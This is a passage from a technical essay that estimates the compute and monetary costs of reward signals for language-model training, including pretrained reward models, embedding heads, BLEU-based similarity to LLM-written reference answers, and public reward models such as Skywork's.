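Pretraining the smaller reward model took as much GPU time as about 12 policy runs, and pretraining the larger one took as much as about 104. These figures don't appear to include the GPU time used to generate the 3.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Pretraining at this scale makes sense for a scorer that many projects will reuse, but not for a single policy.

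A fully trained scorer can also be small. PrefBERT, by Li, Chang and colleagues, has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 rated answers. It processes the reference together with each answer, which roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring if both have the same length. It would still use only about 1% of the operations in the training step above.

Heads on frozen embeddings are cheaper still to train. Sun and colleagues measured the time to train several scorers on 10,000 samples and evaluate them on 4,000:

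| Scorer | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on embeddings (LightGBM) | CPU | 8 seconds |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | CPU | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 reward model | one V100 GPU | 879 seconds |
| Gemma-2B reward model with LoRA | one V100 GPU | 4,755 seconds |

The three-layer network is about 170 times faster than the Gemma model, but only after the embeddings have been computed. Computing them requires a forward pass through the encoder, which takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with about four for a pass of LoRA training and about six for full fine-tuning. Freezing the encoder therefore saves roughly half to two thirds of the compute on the first pass over a new dataset. Larger savings come from storing the embeddings and reusing them.

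Li, Fan and colleagues say that their method, which trains as few as 2,048 weights, needs about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning. Freezing the encoder can't save that much on the same number of examples, because the forward pass alone takes about a third as much computation as full training. They must be comparing their method with a much larger fine-tuning run or leaving out the computation needed to produce the embeddings.

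A single CPU core produced 22,000 training pairs of original and altered captions in 10 seconds. Image pairs needed more compute because an image generator had to produce both versions, and 1,212 pairs took 5 GPU-hours. The method still depends on human-written captions and a labelled benchmark.

Stored embeddings are most useful when a developer scores the same answers many times. Sun and colleagues estimate that testing one reward model in a large best-of-n study takes 6 million forward passes, or over 100 GPU-hours with a 2-billion-parameter model. With stored embeddings, they could test a head on a million answers in about a minute. A policy in training generates new answers at every step, so only the anchor embeddings are reusable.

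CLUE's averages need no gradient training, but a model first has to generate the 20,000 solutions. If each solution is 10,000 tokens long, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would need $6\times10^{17}$ operations to generate them all, about as many as 16 of the training steps above.

### The price of a reference answer

If the reward is similarity to a reference answer, people have to write answers instead of labelling pairs. A robot can learn to kneel from one sentence, but an open-ended text task usually needs a separate reference for every prompt. If a person takes one minute to compare two answers and ten minutes to write a good one, writing references for more than 8,000 prompts would take longer than labelling 80,000 comparisons, the size of Skywork's dataset.

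A language model can write them for much less. For $N$ prompts, the price is

$$N\times\frac{t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per million tokens. Chang and colleagues' references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 300 tokens, for prompts of 80 tokens. At \$3 per million tokens of input and \$15 per million of output, each reference costs about half a cent, which matches the \$237 they report for 50,000.

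Qwen2.5-7B was trained with BLEU on 1,000 difficult prompts, using references from different sources. The prices are from 2025, and the scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Source of the references | Price for 50,000 | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers already in the dataset | none | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | \$92.40 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | \$237.00 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model | no fee, only computation | 41.9 |
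| DeepSeek-V3 | \$23.08 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | none | 34.6 |

The untrained policy scored 34.3, and training with the 8-billion-parameter reward model raised that to 44.1. Using Claude's references instead of DeepSeek's cost ten times as much and improved the score by only 1.2 points, a difference that could easily be random variation between training runs. The existing answers, many written by people, gave the best result at no extra cost. Gemini's references were free but averaged 670 tokens, above the policy's 512-token limit during training.

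Selecting prompts by difficulty adds to the cost. BLEU worked best on hard prompts, where the untrained model's answers had little in common with the references. Training on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave a score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random ones. To find the hardest, a developer needs references for the whole pool and has to run the model on every prompt in it. At Claude's price, references cost \$4.74 for 1,000 random prompts and \$237 for the pool of 50,000.

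References become a larger expense at the scale of Dou and colleagues' experiments, which used 1.25 million prompts. At the prices Chang and colleagues paid for DeepSeek and Claude, references for that many prompts would cost between about \$580 and \$5,900. Dou and colleagues suggest reducing this expense by using references from other prompts that require similar reasoning. In their early tests, POLAR could still give correct answers higher rewards with such references, but they haven't yet tested this systematically. A plain cosine seems less likely to work when the reference is on a different topic.

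A developer who trusts a language model to write references could also have it label preferences. At Claude's 2025 prices and with the same text lengths, having the model compare two answers and give a ten-token verdict costs about \$0.0022, less than half the price of a reference. Labeling 80,000 pairs would cost about \$175, excluding any additional instructions in the prompt. Much of the apparent saving from references therefore comes from replacing people with a model, which is possible with either frozen embeddings or a trained reward model.

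### When a reward model already exists

Anyone whose task suits a public reward model can use one without paying for labels or training. The two Skywork models that Chang and colleagues used ranked fourth and eleventh on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, at the time of their 2025 study. Licences vary between models. Dou and colleagues list InternLM2's reward models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but describe Skywork's licences only as permitting use in academic papers.

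A developer using a ready-made reward model pays only for scoring, which can cost less than references. Eight answers to each of 50,000 prompts make 400,000 answers. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model would score them in 4.4 hours, at 0.0393 seconds each. At an assumed \$3 per GPU-hour, that is about \$13, compared with \$23 for DeepSeek's references and \$237 for Claude's. References can be reused, but Claude's would become cheaper than scoring with the reward model only after about 18 passes over the prompts.

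The calculation favours similarity if one anchor serves the whole task, if the reward model doesn't fit in memory, or if the dataset already contains good answers, as it did in Chang and colleagues' best run. Sun and colleagues mention another case, in which a company uses a language model through a provider's interface and can't host a large scorer. If the provider also returns embeddings, the company can score answers with a small head on an ordinary CPU.

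Ready-made models are least helpful for tasks far from their training data, such as robot poses or Tibetan translation. General-purpose encoders can have the same problem. The Tibetan similarity reward also required training its encoder.
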